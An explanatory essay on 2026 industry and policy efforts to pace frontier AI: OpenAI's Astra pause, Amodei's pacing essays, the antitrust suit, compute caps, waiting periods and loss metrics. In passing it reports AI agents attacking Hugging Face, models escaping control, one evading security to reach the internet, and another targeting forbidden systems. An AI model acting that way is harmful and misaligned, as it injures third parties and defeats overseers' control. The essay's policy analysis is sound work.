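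In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted these promises in a letter, reproduced by thezvi, to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Scientists had just used AI to create new viruses for the first time, and all three companies had reported models escaping their control. Sanders told them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development, and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they didn't.

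Sanders's case against Anthropic was weak because he quoted a 2023 promise that the company had withdrawn six months earlier. Meta had promised to stop only if it could not reduce the risk, and he did not name a Meta model for which that was true. He had a better case against OpenAI, which had just announced that one of its models might be critical. But by his own account, OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had strong safeguards, while he wanted a general pause.

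The letter does show that promises can be useful to outsiders even when they are vague or out of date. Legislators can hold a company to a standard it wrote itself, which is harder to dismiss than one from its critics. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

### What OpenAI did at its own threshold

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case so far of a threshold leading a company to hold back. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was critical. A critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Work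 that met the rules continued.

OpenAI had already slowed down because of an accident rather than because it had reached a threshold. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. When the monitors raised the most serious kind of alarm, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

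OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was critical and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI had some good evidence for its decision. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI also had further layers of protection for attempts that Astra did not refuse. It judged that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not say how large a risk would be too large. Campos had criticized Anthropic for the same omission in 2023.

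In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI did slow down on its own for a few weeks, so he was too pessimistic if that counts as significant. But OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, and it knew roughly how to build the safeguards it was waiting for. Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected to need safeguards that might take years, and no company with a promise still in force has yet had to decide whether to wait that long.

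### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but those promises now depend on other companies. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to delay as needed to match them.

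Karnofsky describes these promises as signals of Anthropic's intentions and doesn't claim that they solve the coordination problem. A company rarely knows enough about its rivals' unreleased models to tell whether the conditions apply. The promise to match rivals also takes effect only after the others have acted, so if every company made it, each could wait forever for the rest without breaking its word.

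In 2023 Campos suggested that companies promise to adopt strict safety measures if all other large developers made the same promise, enforcement was reliable, and the government permitted the agreement under antitrust law. Companies could all sign at the same time, so none would have to go first.

### A pledge for researchers

In May 2026 a LessWrong post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applied this idea to individual employees. Each researcher would promise to stop work on capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier company signed the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The author took the idea partly from biologists who had agreed to stop work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules.

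The proposal leaves *N* and *K* open and would start with a survey of what researchers might accept. It provisionally covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Suppose a stoppage at every company would be worth 30 to a researcher, she would lose 10 in pay and career prospects by walking out, and the stoppage can't succeed without her.

| | Enough others join | Too few others join |
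|---|---|---|
| **She walks out without a pledge** | 20 | −10 |
| **She signs the pledge** | 20 | 0 |
| **She does neither** | 0 | 0 |

Without a pledge, a worker should walk out only if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that enough others will join her. If she can sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough people sign, any chance is enough to justify signing, because she keeps working if too few do. Like the players in an assurance game, she wants to stop if the others do, and the threshold removes her fear of stopping alone.

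The pledge doesn't remove the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others. If enough colleagues have signed without her, an employee gets a payoff of 30 by continuing to work and only 20 by joining them. The pledge therefore depends on people who think they ought to take part, or who believe their signature might be decisive.

Signatories may also break their word once the pledge takes effect. If too many do, the stoppage fails and she has walked out for nothing, so she again needs to be at least one-third confident that enough others will keep their word. But people who have signed are probably more reliable than colleagues who have only said they are worried.

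At least *N* researchers must sign at every company before anyone stops, so the most reluctant workforce has a veto. If *N* is 100 and 200 people sign at each of six companies but only 99 at the seventh, nobody stops, even though 1,299 researchers are willing to. Lowering *N* makes success more likely, but losing 30 people might barely affect a company with thousands of staff. A company left out of the agreement can catch up while the others are stopped. One commenter estimated that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long stoppage would need xAI's staff to join.

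A longer stoppage gives governments more time to respond, but fewer people can afford to take part. A company can wait out a short one, especially if AI agents do much of the work in the meantime. The same commenter feared that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author thought companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not have a large effect for much longer.

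**Anonymity.** Organisers would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, publishing only the number of signatures at each unnamed company. Researchers would then be identified only alongside many others. But someone whose name leaked could lose their job, and a researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse. In the example, if a failed pledge has a 10% chance of leaking her name, and a leak would harm her as much as walking out, signing is worthwhile only if the pledge has at least a 5% chance of success.

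The organisers have to check that signatories work where they say they do, or impostors could trigger a walkout. The obvious check is to send a message to a work email address, but the employer might see it, and the author admits that probably no method is free of risk. Signatories would also have to withdraw their pledges when they changed jobs.

The author thinks even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that the industry can't regulate itself. But opponents of regulation could as easily say the failure showed that researchers weren't very worried. More than 1,200 employees signed the July 2026 letter, so some companies may be able to reach a threshold of 100, but the letter did not commit its signers to stop work.

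## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

### The Hugging Face attack and the July letter

In July 2026 OpenAI's swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. People who wanted a slowdown could now point to a real incident instead of a forecast. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had milder incidents. Amodei thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

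About a week later, on 28 July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories say that society may need to buy time, but that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down. Both people who wanted an immediate slowdown and people who thought one premature could therefore sign.

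Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. thezvi reproduces a count of the signatures alongside each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Approximate headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The shares are small, but thezvi observes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. Anthropic's staff supplied almost half of the signatures, perhaps partly because they knew their chief executive agreed with them. Musk's SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Some of the anonymous signers may have feared their employers, and others may just have wanted privacy.

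Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

Nate Soares thought the letter played down the danger. It opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether their bridge will collapse and begin a joint statement by saying that it could improve people's commutes. thezvi also wanted stronger wording, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and had allowed so many people to sign. He is probably right, but the ambiguity also means that the signatures show how many insiders are worried without showing what kind of slowdown they would accept.

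### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. By Berkowitz's account, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the essay pointed in the right direction but its details still needed work.

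None of these replies gave a speed or a date. Berkowitz wondered whether the companies would even agree on what "slow" meant. Altman did announce one real sacrifice in an interview Fortune released that day, saying that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But a company can have other reasons to delay a share sale, and a delay doesn't slow its research.

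The companies' declarations that they wanted to slow down did little to show whether they were in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Such declarations are good news in an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might make them too, because it gains if its rivals believe it and hold back. Somebody would have to check what the companies did next to find out which game they were in, and Amodei's plan began with a way to do so.

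### Amodei's three steps

The first step is for each frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

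Evaluators matter for any slowdown because a company can keep racing with a model it hasn't released, and evaluators who work on site are much more likely to find out than outsiders are.

In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

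The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival governments to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and setting a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

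Amodei doesn't insist on taking the steps in order. A company can take the first step by itself, but the second requires an agreement between competitors, and someone sued over it within a week.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the four largest carmakers agreed to postpone their next models, customers would have to wait for better cars, and none of the four would risk losing sales to the others. An agreement to postpone better AI models would affect customers in much the same way.

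Wanting to make AI safer may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that anyone who thinks competition is bad for safety should take the argument to Congress. AI companies would probably find it easier to defend an agreement on how to test models than an agreement to slow down, since competitors in many industries share safety standards without agreeing to sell less.

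On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly through their public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress will make subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. The coverage dates from September and describes only the complaint, not any ruling.

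The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if the public leaves safety to "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful companies. He does not want those companies to go as fast as they can, either. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that his clients don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object only to the second of Amodei's steps, and only if the companies take it privately.

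The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that there was an agreement. Leaders at three companies praised an essay by the head of a fourth. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but none of the three publicly promised to slow down by a stated amount. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show that subscribers lost anything, since the companies have kept releasing better models. The suit could still discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers may advise it not to discuss release dates with rivals while a court considers whether such talk is illegal.

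Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his September essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Both positions are reasonable, because a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without anyone's permission, but two companies that promise each other to delay are taking a legal risk.

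The waiver might also have to be broader than Amodei suggested, because one that covered only conversations might not protect a promise to delay a model. Customers can sue too, so the protection would need a basis in statute, not just a decision by the Justice Department not to prosecute.

Researchers had worked on joint pauses well before 2026. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails, and that other developers then pause related work too. Developers who arranged this among themselves would face the same antitrust problem, but they wouldn't need an agreement if a law required the pauses, which is one advantage of the approach Amodei took in November.

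### The November principles

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. They would also have to publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.

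The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI for years to improve their chips' calculations and filter their data, and that nobody worries about this. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person understanding the process. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should let it. To separate the two cases, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much more capable model to make future models more capable. An agency could make the wait substantially longer.

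The last principle, pacing, would let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain capability levels if safety and security have not kept up.

Amodei also says that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm. This is a clear change from Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's passages on federal law with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts the plan's assumption that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

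Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the first three principles. He also wants the government to be able to block models, though he expects every such decision to be contested. He mainly disagrees about how much time is needed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

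### How much time a wait would buy

A waiting period slows research by making people work with an older model. If the boost that AI gives to research doubles every six months, a model two months behind the best one provides about 79% of the best model's boost. If the boost doubles every month, the older model provides only 25%. A wait of fixed length therefore slows research only a little in ordinary times and more when progress speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants it to.

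Several people have tried to estimate the delay.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two points | Lifland |

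*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because each model arrives later and then has its own wait. The difference is small because researchers keep working with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

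These results are less independent than they look because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress will speed up. Lifland also warns that his estimates are very uncertain. But if those estimates are even roughly right, the waiting period Amodei proposes would not gain the year or two he hoped for in September. An agency could lengthen the waiting period, as Lifland recommends.

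Lifland assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make ten small improvements in a row and argue that none was significant.

### Limits on computing power

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had set out four ways for the US government to slow American companies. It starts with the crudest, a temporary pause ordered by the government, because that needs the least preparation. The government could, for instance, make companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

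Under the second option, companies would have to use a minimum share of their computing power, such as 70%, to serve customers and another share, such as 25%, for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that each company had published all the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals.

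The third option is a longer version of Amodei's wait. Companies could use a model to automate AI research only after a set period, such as nine months, had passed since it finished training. Lifland and colleagues would choose this or the minimum shares, but not both.

The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's activities, and the government would cap it at, for example, a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if a competent government ran it, because companies would have a reason to choose safer methods even if those methods were ten times less efficient. But a limit of 1% a month would allow a risk of more than 11% a year, and nobody knows how to measure such a risk to within a factor of ten.

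By November the group had a more detailed proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research cuts this to 19% and gives most of the freed computing power to its customers. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by a year. By the group's own estimates, this would gain much more time than a 60- to 90-day wait.

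Such a limit depends on what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean would include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. RLHF would count, for example, although Christiano developed it for alignment. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also think it better to include too much than too little, since companies will relabel their work to get around the limit. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their chips for safety. The broad definitions are sensible for enforcement, but they would make it harder to do safety research that also makes models more useful.

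Audited records would be useful even to people who prefer a waiting period. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An evaluator who wants to confirm that a new model isn't helping with research has to know what all the chips are being used for.

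Waits and limits on computing power can also work together. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the limits as about as good as the waits or slightly better, and would ideally have both. A limit slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect later. Because they rate the two so closely, elifland and romeo think advocates should push for whichever is easier to get.

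### Safety cases

Many people in the industry would rather require companies to make a safety case for each model, which is an argument, with evidence, that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their objections. Amodei's fifth principle is close to this idea.

Safety-case-based pacing is attractive because companies would slow down only when there was a reason to. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let the company continue, and they would probably approve models that they shouldn't. The company would then continue as before, but with the auditors' approval.

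He also thinks a rule of this kind acts too late, because a company that waits until danger is near may be less able to stop than it expects. The rule doesn't address the risk that thieves will steal a company's methods before it has built anything dangerous. Rivals also have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, but slowing down now would show them that it is serious.

The last argument is good, and the history of Anthropic's withdrawn promise supports it. But Westover admits that risk assessment must play some part in deciding how fast to go. Without it, a government has no good way to choose between a limit of 15% and one of 50%, or to know when to lift either. The AI Futures Project believes the world should slow down with crude tools first and develop better ones in the time this gains.

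### How to tell how fast AI is improving

A government that limits the pace of AI development has to measure it. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed in November that companies use pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity expresses loss as the number of equally likely choices that would be as hard to predict. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 and a loss of about 2.3. If the probability rises to one in eight, the perplexity falls to 8 and the loss to about 2.1.

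Pachocki suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each promise not to cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He also published OpenAI's record, going back to GPT-3.5, although this showed competitors how far along the company was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

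Anthropic responded on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. This is a small example of one company's openness leading a rival to do the same, and neither company waited for a law.

Loss reflects better methods as well as more chips. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers it much better than computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. Kaplan says researchers can also use loss to forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining.

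But Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities. If companies limited only loss, they would have a strong reason to put more effort into the second stage. They would also have to measure loss on the same text and make sure that no model had been trained on it.

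The obvious alternative is to test what the finished models can do. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined score from many tests, some of them secret so that companies can't train for them. But METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A regulator would probably need both kinds of evidence, and would still have to act on an uncertain estimate.

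In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means." This was a little unfair to the AI Futures Project, but true of most politicians and executives who had endorsed pacing. He expects governments to try it soon, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

### What the companies have done since September

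The four companies whose leaders spoke on 12 September have behaved quite differently since then.

| Company | What its leaders said | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The whole industry must slow down, and Congress should require it | Let in embedded evaluators, postponed pretraining, promised a 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Delayed training after a security failure, published its loss record |
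| Google DeepMind | Amodei's direction is correct | Google accepted the White House's deadlines for oversight |
| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | SpaceX accepted the same deadlines |

Anthropic has done the most. Amodei says embedded evaluators have begun work there. The company postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January to improve their alignment and better protect them against theft. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better tools for detecting misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

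Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales and prestige to its competitors while its researchers keep finding better methods to use when the training run starts. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but it does little to slow AI. Moving more than 100 people out of capabilities research may do more, especially as they include several of its most senior leaders.

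The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. A company can ask for a stricter rule than it will follow alone without contradicting itself, since a law would bind its rivals too. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

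OpenAI had a more immediate reason to stop. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security measures and gained access to the internet. OpenAI had also interrupted training after the Hugging Face attack. Both decisions slowed OpenAI down, but they were responses to its own accidents and would have made sense even if nobody had proposed pacing. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and for limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their statement did not commit OpenAI to a particular delay.

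Google's position is less clear. The day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's latest major advance. Google was openly benefiting from the process Amodei wanted to slow, though it wasn't breaking a promise, because Hassabis had said only that Amodei's direction was correct.

New models have continued to appear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's second essay, and both remain available during the company's pause on new releases. Customers have not yet experienced the stagnation that the antitrust plaintiffs fear.

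The companies have made one joint arrangement with the government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to machines that surpass people. Its commitments are voluntary. According to Amodei, it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

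Neither deadline limits how fast anyone may improve a model. The auditors could make such a limit possible later, if they get enough access to see what the companies' chips are doing. So far, each company that has slowed down has done so alone and has decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic's next decision is due in January, when it must judge whether its security and alignment work has gone well enough to begin the training run it postponed.
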